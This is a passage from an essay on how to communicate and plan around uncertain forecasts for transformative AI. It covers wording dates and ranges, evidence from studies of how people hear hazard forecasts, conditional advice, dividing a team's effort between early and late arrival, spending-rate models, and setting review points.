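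The complaint is convincing when the change in a forecast is small. A small change affects the choice only near the date at which the recommendation changes, and there the two options are worth about the same, so choosing the wrong one does little harm. But what counts as small depends on how near the median is. If the student's median moved from 2055 to 2053, his chance of AI arriving by any given date would rise by at most 2.4 percentage points. If his adviser's moved from 2028 to 2030, her chance of AI arriving by late 2029 would fall from 61% to 39%.

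Many decisions, such as whether to start a five-year doctorate, depend on whether someone expects transformative AI in 2028 or in 2055. An adviser should first look for a plan that does well on both forecasts, and if she finds one, she doesn't need to mention the date. Otherwise, she should say which date her advice assumes, so that the reason for it is clear.

### Ten years of research or ten years of waiting

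"Ten years" is ambiguous even when two people mean the same event. The technology might need ten years of steady research, or companies might be able to build it in two years and choose to wait another eight. In a discussion of whether early arrival is safer, one commenter pointed out that people call both "10 year timelines".

A delay caused by the need for more research calls for different safety work than a delay caused by a pause. Ten years of research could make today's methods obsolete, along with safety work that depends on them. If companies pause shortly before they reach transformative AI, the systems they eventually build may be much like the ones safety researchers studied during the pause, so work on current models would keep more of its value.

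Chips would also keep improving during a pause. Another commenter imagined that after a ten-year delay, the resulting AI might run on a small cluster of computers or even a laptop, which would put it within reach of small projects. A pause could also end suddenly if a new government abandoned it. So a project that relies on a pause should produce something useful early.

A year of waiting may be worth more to safety researchers than a year of ordinary progress. One participant in the same discussion thought most safety work so far was less than a tenth as valuable as work done close to the danger. If later years are twice as valuable as present ones, giving up a year now to gain half a year later breaks even. On that view, eight years with nearly finished systems would be better than eight years of slow progress towards them, provided companies let safety researchers use those systems.

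The AI Futures Project's recent forecasts leave out deliberate slowdowns, so comparing them with a date that allows for a pause exaggerates the disagreement. If a campaigner who expects a pause tells officials that AI is ten years away, they may conclude that they don't need to pause. It would be clearer to say "about two years if nobody slows down, or ten if governments agree to wait".

### How people hear a year or a range

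In his Forethought essay, Ord says most people treat a named year as the moment they can start complaining that nothing has happened. A forecaster who names her median should expect this complaint half the time, even if her probabilities are accurate. If she names her most likely year, which usually comes before the median, she should expect it more often.

The AI Futures Project tried to prevent this misunderstanding in *AI 2027* by mentioning the uncertainty several times and explaining in a footnote that 2027 was no longer Kokotajlo's median. According to Lifland and colleagues, articles in the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror still implied that the group had been confident about 2027. Inc's headline began "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027". Kokotajlo has explained that the group considered moving the story about a year later, but that this would have taken a lot of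 work and barely changed the implications. That was a sensible reason to keep the original dates, but readers who saw only the title would have missed the caveats.

Ord also thinks that some people who disagree about timelines have similar distributions but emphasise different parts of them. One says AI could transform the world within a few years, and another says it will more likely take 10 to 20. Both statements are true on Ord's own forecast. The student could truthfully say that there is nearly a one in five chance of transformative AI within ten years, or that it is four times as likely to take longer. If he said only one of these, he could sound like an alarmist or a sceptic.

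For *The Communication of Uncertain Scientific Advice During Natural Hazard Events*, Doyle, Johnston and colleagues (2011) surveyed 179 people, about half of them scientists, on how they interpret dated forecasts of natural disasters. One question gave a volcano a 68–88% chance of erupting over the next ten years and asked how likely an eruption was in particular years. When the wording was "in the next 10 years", 23 people rated an eruption more likely in year 10 than in year 1, 6 rated it less likely and 45 rated the two years equally. With "within the next 10 years", the figures were 16, 8 and 48, and the difference between the years was no longer statistically significant.

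Doyle and colleagues assumed that every year was equally likely, although this wasn't stated in the question. Their results were also preliminary. A later study by Doyle, McClure and colleagues, *Communicating likelihoods and probabilities in forecasts of volcanic eruptions*, tested windows shorter than a week. People again placed the risk late in the window, and this time the word "within" didn't correct this.

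This error would matter more for the 2028 forecaster than for the 2055 forecaster. She gives AI a 91% chance of arriving within ten years, and 85% of that chance falls in the first five. Only 38% of his ten-year chance falls in the first five years, so a listener who expected AI towards the end of the ten years would be roughly right. She should therefore also give a nearer date, for example by saying "78% within five years and 91% within ten".

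Forecasts are also hard to compare when their time windows differ. *Uncertainty and decision making*, another study of volcanic forecasts, found that many people misunderstood how a probability relates to its time window, and that more of them chose to evacuate in the less likely of two scenarios. For AI, a 20% chance within five years may sound less urgent than a 30% chance within twenty. But if the risk is constant within each window, the first is 4.4% a year and the second only 1.8%. Someone comparing two forecasts should first convert them to the same window.

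An adviser should give probabilities as numbers and say what she thinks they justify doing. People may not interpret verbal probabilities as intended. When Doyle and colleagues asked people what probability they associated with "very likely", which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had defined as 90–99%, only 31% of their best estimates fell in that range. People can also disagree about what a number justifies. Some participants in a rehearsal for a volcanic eruption in Auckland regarded a 50% chance as low, while others thought it called for immediate action.

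### Does a wide range sound ignorant?

Ord wants people to communicate broad timelines, but a listener may take a wide range to mean that the speaker knows very little. *Climate scientists’ wide prediction intervals are more likely*, by Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues, reports five experiments in which a total of 923 people saw forecasts from imaginary teams of climate scientists. One team might predict warming of 1.1–6.4°C and another 2.2–5.4°C. The wider range must be at least as likely to be correct, because it contains the narrower one. But only about 40% of participants chose the wider range when asked which forecast was more likely or more certain to be correct.

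People judge a narrow forecast harshly when the outcome falls outside its range. Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018), in *The boundary effect*, told 248 people about two geologists' forecasts of how far a flood would spread. One gave a 50% chance that it would reach 4–7 km, and the other gave a 90% chance that it would reach 2–9 km. The two forecasts were compatible, and the narrow one left a 50% chance that the flood would end outside its range. But when the flood ended outside the narrow range and inside the wide one, people rated the narrow forecast 3.17 out of 7 for correctness, on average, and the wide one 6.06.

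Stating the probabilities may make a wide range look better from the start. In an earlier experiment without them, 88% of people thought the geologist with the narrow range was more certain, and 87% thought that geologist had the more advanced model. When the probabilities were included, 87% thought the geologist with the wide range was more certain, and 58% thought that geologist had the more advanced model. But one experiment was about lava and the other about floods, so the probabilities may not explain the whole change. Still, "an 80% chance that it arrives between 2029 and 2065" is probably safer than a bare range or a single year.

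### Should public warnings lean early or late?

One reader of *AI 2027* thought leaders in the field should be somewhat conservative about dates when they address the public, because 2027 seemed to require everything to go unusually fast. Another answered that it might be just as prudent to warn people that a serious danger could come much earlier than expected, even if it is less than 50% likely to come that soon.

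The second reader is right that a danger doesn't have to be probable to justify preparing for it. Ord compares officials who ignore the chance that transformative AI arrives early to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He fears that ministers who hear a wide range of dates will pick whichever one they like, or wait until they are more certain, when only crude responses will be possible. But the mayor needs to hear the 20% as well as the date. If the warning only names next year and the volcano doesn't erupt, the town will be less likely to listen the following year.

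The evidence so far suggests that stating an early date has little effect on how concerned people are. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to four groups. Three groups each read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions by a given year (2026, 2030 or 2060), and the control group received no date. According to the abstract of their paper, *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), earlier dates generally didn't make people more worried about losing jobs or more supportive of a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. The three dated groups taken together were more concerned about unemployment than the control group, but they didn't want different policies.

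UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 group was significantly more worried about job loss. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more believable than a date two years away. They didn't test this explanation, and a significant result in only one group doesn't prove that 2060 worried people more than 2026 did.

An older survey experiment also found no clear effect. In *Trend across time*, GovAI, an AI governance research centre, asked Americans whether they agreed that automation and AI would create more jobs than they eliminated. The question specified the next 10, 20 or 50 years, or no period, and the answers didn't differ significantly. Both experiments were about jobs, so people might react differently to a date for a catastrophe. Attitudes may also have changed since 2024.

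Neither experiment measured what people did afterwards, and there seems to be no experiment on whether a date for AI changes behaviour. The closest evidence is about earthquake forecasts. McClure, Doyle and Velluppillai (2015), in *A tale of two cities*, gave 200 people in Wellington and Christchurch official-style forecasts. People judged an earthquake in Wellington more likely towards the end of a 50-year window, but they were no more likely to say they would prepare then than earlier. So misreading when a danger is likely to come may not change people's plans to prepare, though the survey didn't measure actual preparations.

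Public writers also have an incentive to sound more certain than they are. *Apocalypse now?* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021) reviewed forecasts of climate catastrophe and found that those that mentioned uncertainty had a smaller online presence. Scientists mentioned uncertainty far more often than others did. Admitting uncertainty may not have caused the smaller presence, since scientists' forecasts may differ in other ways. But if confident forecasts spread more easily, the public will mostly hear the ones most likely to embarrass the field later.

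An adviser can warn the public about early arrival without claiming that it is the most likely outcome. A person with Ord's forecast could tell a minister that transformative AI has about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, and that the government should have an emergency plan ready. If it doesn't arrive in that time, the forecast will still have been reasonable. Ord thinks the wider world prepares too little for early arrival, while people who already work on AI risk may prepare too little for late arrival. A speech to a parliament could therefore emphasise the next five years, and a talk to AI safety researchers could spend more time on the decades after that, but both should give the same probabilities.

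### One piece of advice in three versions

Suppose a policy researcher can spend one year writing a guide for officials who inspect AI companies, or five years setting up a course to train inspectors. If each is ready before transformative AI arrives, the course will do twice as much good as the guide. To keep the example simple, neither loses value if AI comes much later. The researcher's adviser has a median of 2028, and could put her recommendation in any of these ways:

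1. "Write the guide and leave the course to someone else."
2. "AI is coming in 2028, so write the guide."
3. "Write the guide if you think there is more than about a 55% chance that AI able to take over the world will arrive within the next five years. Otherwise set up the course, which I think would do twice as much good if it were ready in time."

The table shows what the two forecasters could do with each version if they were in the researcher's position.

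| Version | 2028 forecaster | 2055 forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| No date | Writes the guide, which is her better option, but can't check the reasoning | Writes the guide if he trusts the adviser, and loses 46% of the value he could expect from the course |
| Bare date | Agrees with the date and writes the guide | Rejects the date, and doesn't know whether his own is late enough to change the advice |
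| Condition | Gives AI a 78% chance of arriving within five years, so writes the guide | Gives it a 7% chance, so sets up the course |

The 55% comes from comparing each project's chance of being ready in time. The course does twice as much good, so it is the better choice if its chance is more than half the guide's. With forecasts as broad as the two used here, the options are equally good for someone with a median in early 2031. That person gives the guide an 88% chance of being ready in time and the course 44%, so they see a 56% chance that AI arrives within five years, before the course is ready.

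The condition also helps people whose forecasts fall between the two forecasters'. Someone with a median at the end of 2030 might ignore advice that gives only the date, because 2028 seems too early, even though the guide is still slightly better for them. They would lose only about 3% of the expected value by choosing the course, so the adviser can round the percentage in the condition, and the person being advised doesn't need a very precise forecast.

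Even if he accepts the 2028 forecaster's date, he may disagree with her about how much more good the course would do than the guide. If he thinks it would do three times as much, he should write the guide only if he gives AI more than about a 75% chance of arriving within five years. If she states only the date, she hides this disagreement by implying that anyone who accepts 2028 should write the guide. She would still write the guide if she thought the course would do three times as much good, but at four times she should set up the course.

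If the student asks what the adviser expects, she can tell him, preferably after he has written down his own probability so that he doesn't just copy hers. In conversation she can shorten the condition to "If you expect AI within five years, write the guide; otherwise set up the course." That takes only a few seconds longer to say than the version with the bare date, and he could use it without first deciding whether she is right about 2028.

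## Dividing work among people who disagree, and deciding when to revise

An adviser can give conditional advice and let each listener apply their own forecast. But a team with one budget needs a single plan, even if half its members expect transformative AI in 2028 and the other half in 2055. Sometimes they can agree on who should do what without first agreeing on the date.

### What the disagreement is evidence of

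In his Forethought essay, Ord argues that when well-informed experts keep disagreeing, everyone should hold a broad forecast. To keep a narrow one, a person has to believe that equally well-informed people are very unlikely to see the matter more clearly, when this happens about half the time. The experts also come from different fields, so nobody is in a good position to judge all their evidence. Many of their own forecasts are already broad. Ord compares three from 2023, by Kokotajlo, Erdil and Ajeya Cotra, for AI able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. The medians were far apart but the distributions overlapped a good deal, and he thinks it would be reasonable for a planner to combine the three.

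Greenblatt replied that deferring to other experts doesn't move him much towards later dates. It makes his forecast a bit wider and its median somewhat later, but it also raises the probability he gives to very early arrival. He usually publishes figures close to what he would believe without deferring, because he doesn't want people to copy forecasts that he has partly copied from others. He admits that he can't fully separate his own views from other people's, since he formed his by talking to many people. Another researcher, who wants more work on slow projects, is uneasy about giving probabilities at all. People readily repeat them, and can't tell from them which parts of a forecast its owner has thought about and which are guesses.

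A majority deserves less weight when some of its members copied their forecasts from others. Suppose eight of a team's ten members expect AI in 2028 and two expect it in 2055. If the team weights the two forecasts by head count, a five-year project has a 36% chance of finishing in time. But if seven of the eight took their date from the eighth, and the other two each worked out their own, the team has only three independent opinions. Two of those are for the later date, so weighting the three equally raises the chance to 69%. The seven have probably done some thinking of their own, so the best figure is somewhere in between. Before discussing the date, members should write down their probabilities, their reasons and how much they are relying on other people.

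A team can also agree too much because of who joined it. Early in 2026, 59 people at a summit for leaders in the field gave the year by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving, and half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the middle half of the answers for full automation ran from about 2045 to some time after 2120, according to one reader of the results. The surveys asked different questions and were more than two years apart, but people who expect AI late are also less likely to make a career of AI safety, so a safety team's average forecast probably leans early.

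### An equal mixture of the two forecasts

If a team trusts the 2028 forecaster and the 2055 forecaster equally, it can average their probabilities. A five-year project has a 22% chance of finishing in time on the 2028 forecast and 93% on the 2055 forecast, for an average of about 58%. For a ten-year project, the average of 9% and 81% is 45%. Using the averaged probabilities, the five-year project has to be worth about 1.5 times as much as a one-year project to be the better choice, compared with 3.2 times on the 2028 forecast and 1.07 times on the 2055 forecast.

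The year 2034 would be a poor one to plan for, even though the mixture's median falls in August of that year. The chance that AI arrives between 2032 and 2036 is only 12%, compared with 42% that it arrives within five years and 32% that it takes more than twenty. Averaging the two years instead of the probabilities is worse, because it gives a date in mid-2042 and the mixture puts only about 6% on 2040 to 2044.

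### Why a team should split its work

Even if everyone accepts the mixture, they shouldn't all do the same work, because each extra person on a problem usually adds less than the one before. The mixture gives transformative AI a 55% chance of arriving within ten years. Suppose a team of 20 is alone in the field, the stakes are equal at both dates, and returns are logarithmic, as in the earlier comparison of early and late work. The team should then assign 11 people to work that assumes early arrival and 9 to work that assumes late arrival. With that split, one more person would add about the same amount to either group, since 0.55/11 and 0.45/9 are both 0.05.

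A real team joins a field where other people are already working. If 700 of them were preparing for early arrival and 300 for late arrival, an extra person would do 1.9 times as much good preparing for late arrival as for early arrival, so all 20 team members should prepare for late arrival. If 300 were preparing for early arrival and 700 for late arrival, an extra person would do 2.9 times as much good preparing for early arrival. A small team should therefore pay more attention to the balance of the whole field than to its own.

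Funders can make this mistake together, even if they share a perfectly accurate forecast, as the researcher who is uneasy about probabilities points out. If AI will probably come soon, each funder picks the best few projects on its own list, and these are all quick ones. Slow projects then get no money, although according to the forecast they have a fair chance of being useful. Researchers stop proposing slow projects because they don't expect to get funded, and funders who see few good proposals for them conclude that they aren't missing much.

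### How the field divides its effort

Nobody seems to have counted how much safety work is aimed at each date, and two people who have considered it disagree. Ord thinks the safety community, unlike governments, already puts extra effort into preparing for early arrival as a precaution, and may even be betting on it. He has seen many more appeals for work aimed at very early dates than at late ones, but says it is hard to know what everyone is doing.

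Michael Dickens, who reviewed parts of the field for the research group Rethink Priorities, believes that the large majority of current safety work is most useful if transformative AI takes two decades or more to arrive. He puts the chance that it arrives within five years at 25–75%, and thinks work for that case would be neglected even if the chance were only 10%. This imbalance puzzles him because so many people in the field say they expect AI soon. He explains it partly by suggesting that the field attracts people who like research and who consider what will add to knowledge before what will be useful soon.

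Ord and Dickens could both be right, because Ord is judging mainly by what people call for and Dickens by what they do. Someone can argue publicly for planning around 2028 while working on a research programme that will take ten years. Dickens also cites an estimate from LinkedIn data that AI governance has three researchers for every advocate. But this ratio doesn't show whether their work suits an early or a late arrival of transformative AI, since a researcher can answer a question for a vote next month and an advocate can spend a decade building a movement.

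A reader of Delaney's essay suggested a table with projects in the rows, arrival dates for transformative AI in the columns, and a rough estimate of leverage in each cell. Comparing the table with where people currently work would show which valuable work is short of people. A funder could start by asking each of its grant recipients when their work will be useful and how much of it would still be useful if transformative AI arrived at a different date. It could then publish the totals so other funders could add theirs.

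### Giving people the date that suits their position

Delaney's advice that company staff should prepare for earlier dates than high-school students can help even when the two groups disagree about the date. Suppose an engineer who can improve a frontier company's security this year agrees with the 2055 forecaster, and a teenager agrees with the 2028 forecaster. If AI arrives within ten years, the engineer's preparations for early arrival would be worth 10 points and the teenager's 1. If it arrives later, the engineer's preparations for late arrival would be worth 6 points and the teenager's 5. For simplicity, preparations for one period are worth nothing if AI arrives in the other. The table gives the total expected value of their work.

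| Who prepares for which date | On the engineer's forecast | On the teenager's forecast | On the equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer late, teenager early, as each believes | 5.1 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Engineer early, teenager late, as their positions suggest | 5.9 | 9.6 | 7.7 |

Both should prefer the second arrangement. The engineer still expects AI in 2055 and would give up 6 points of late work to gain 5 from the teenager, but the early work is a useful extra. The teenager gains far more by her own forecast, because someone in a much better position is now preparing for the date she fears. They don't need to agree on a date or even on a mixture, but each has to trust the other to do the work.

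This exchange doesn't always work. If the teenager's late work were worth only 3 points, the engineer would prefer to prepare for late arrival and let her do as she liked. People may also work less hard on a plan they don't believe in. In the example, the engineer would accept the exchange as long as this reduced the pair's output by less than about 15%.

### A model of how fast to spend

A funder also has to decide how much to spend each year and how much to save. In October 2022, Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer of the Center on Long-Term Risk published a model of this choice. In the model, one funder controls all the money for AI safety, about $4 billion, and wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. Each year the funder spends some on research and some on influence over AI developers and governments, and invests the rest. The investments grow by 20% a year at first, slowing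 towards 8.5%.

Spending has strongly diminishing returns. Doubling a year's research budget produces only 1.23 times as much new research, and doubling the influence budget produces only 1.15 times as much new influence. Influence also loses half its value in about three years. As research and influence accumulate, the chance of success rises along an S-shaped curve like the one discussed earlier. The table shows roughly what share of its capital the funder should have spent each year from 2022 to 2030.

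| Median date for AGI | If safety is easy | If it is of medium difficulty | If it is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

A funder who expects AGI sooner should always spend faster, but the difference is much greater if safety is hard. A funder who expects AGI in 2050 and thinks safety is hard can save until they have enough to reach the steep part of the curve. A funder who expects it in 2030 doesn't have time to do that. So two funders who disagree about dates could have quite similar budgets if both think safety is easy, but should expect their budgets to differ far more if both think it is hard.

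Cook and Corlouer estimated that the community was spending at most 3% a year. On the forum, they estimated that the best schedule would be 5–35% better than the community's projected spending, while the version on the Center's website gives 15–50%. One reader thought 5–35% seemed a large improvement for such a simple change, but that other mistakes might matter as much. The reader also suspected that raising spending so sharply would do harm that the model omits, such as giving the community a reputation for extravagance. The model assumes that there are always more projects to fund, even if each is less good than the last.

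Another reviewer liked the approach but found mistakes that he thought made the numbers unreliable. For example, the value of money spent after a warning that AGI was close seemed to depend on the units it was counted in. Cook replied that the main results assume no such spending. The model's starting estimate of the community's wealth, $32.3 billion, was also soon out of date, because it included $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, which collapsed the following month.

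The reviewer's more lasting objection was to the assumption of a single funder. When there are several, each has to anticipate what the others will do. If the 2028 forecaster is about to spend most of her fund, her spending will partly cover the possibility that transformative AI arrives early, which gives the 2055 forecaster a reason to save more than he would alone. Their combined budget could therefore be sensible even if they spend at very different rates.

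In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (2022), Cook applied the model to a funder unsure whether the median date was 2027 or 2039. Changing the weight on the earlier date by less than ten percentage points made little or no difference to the value of the best schedule, and even a move from 40% to 60% made very little. Only people who were nearly certain of one date had much to gain from changing their minds. Cook's summary and detailed results conflict on who would gain more. In the summary, moving from near certainty in the later date to the earlier one gains 40%, and the reverse gains 20%. But the detailed results show the largest gains for people who were wrongly confident in the early date.

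The team of 20 also doesn't need very precise weights. If it gave the 2028 forecaster a weight of 60% instead of 40%, it would move about three people from preparing for late arrival to preparing for early arrival. With logarithmic returns, choosing the wrong one of these two divisions would do slightly less harm than losing one member of staff. So once the members agree that neither forecast deserves a weight near zero, they have little to gain from arguing further about the weights.

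### The proposal to reconsider in 2028

A plan based on a mixture should change as evidence comes in, and people find it easier to decide what would count as evidence before they see it. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2025, proposes that if the situation in January 2028 feels "basically like it does today", people worried about AI should pause and seriously reconsider their focus on doom. The post compares this to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share if its price falls to a set level. It also suggests that some of the alarm may come from people's own distress, which would make the danger always seem to be growing, whatever AI was doing.

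A stop-loss rule needs a clear trigger, but the author admitted to having no precise definition of "basically like it does today". Readers also objected to the date. One said that most people he knew with fairly early forecasts thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, so by around 80% of recorded predictions, a quiet 2028 wouldn't be a sign that things were going markedly slower than expected. The author had mostly heard people worry about the next few years and hadn't known this. Another reader suggested 2032 or 2034, because he expected the growth of computing power to slow by around 2030.

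The readers were right that a year without transformative AI would prove little. Even the 2028 forecaster gives a 72% chance that it won't have arrived by January 2028. If a team began by weighting the two forecasters equally, its absence by then should lower her weight only from 50% to 42%. If it still hadn't arrived, her weight would fall to 27% by the end of 2029 and 19% by the end of 2031. As another reader pointed out, the delay would also be almost no evidence about how dangerous AI will be when it arrives.

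### Choosing the observations, the date and the change of plan

A review is more useful if it looks at developments before transformative AI arrives that the two forecasters predict differently. One reader of the 2028 proposal already expected language models to stall by then and still forecast superintelligence for around 2035, so a stall wouldn't have changed his mind. Each member should therefore say in advance how likely they think each result is, and the team should drop any observation that everyone expects.

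Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives several reasons why AI might arrive later than expected, two of which a team could check. A worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028 could slow progress more than people expect, and AI's inability to keep learning and remembering might hold it back. The table adds two measurements discussed earlier: the one METR made inside Anthropic, and the test by Kirgis and colleagues on unpublished research questions.

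| What to check at the end of 2028 | Result that favours early arrival | Result that favours late arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI progress inside a leading company | At least four times the historical pace | Still about twice the historical pace, or slower |
| AI agents' answers to unpublished research questions | Expert reviewers would accept most of the papers | Reviewers reject them for the same poor judgement as in 2026 |
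| Effect of a shortage of computing power | Better algorithms keep progress at its old speed | Progress slows along with the supply of chips |
| Learning on the job | Agents improve over months of work, as new staff do | Agents still depend on notes to remember earlier work |

Suppose the team uses only the research test and agrees that, if transformative AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, agents have a 60% chance of passing under the 2028 forecaster's view and a 20% chance under the 2055 forecaster's. Two years without an arrival would lower the 2028 forecaster's weight to 34%. Her weight would then rise to 60% if the agents passed and fall to 20% if they failed. The team would give AI a 61% chance of arriving in the following ten years after a pass and 35% after a failure. Under the rule used earlier, it would assign 12 people to work on early arrival after a pass and 7 after a failure,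 compared with 11 now.

So the team can already identify the four people who would move to late work if the agents failed. It should give them projects that reach a useful stage by the end of 2028 and write down what each person would do next. It should also ask someone outside the team to judge the result, since members who have spent two years on a plan will be tempted to find reasons to keep it. If the team relies on several observations, it should avoid counting the same evidence twice. For example, if agents learned to do research well, progress inside the company would probably speed up too.

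The team doesn't need to reopen the question after every new forecast. If it changed its projects whenever a forecast moved as much as Jurkovic's did in 2026, it would finish very few of them. Between reviews, it could ignore any news that would change the 2028 forecaster's weight by less than ten percentage points. An earlier review would make sense after something much larger, such as a leading company handing most of its research to AI, or the US and China agreeing to stop training more powerful systems.
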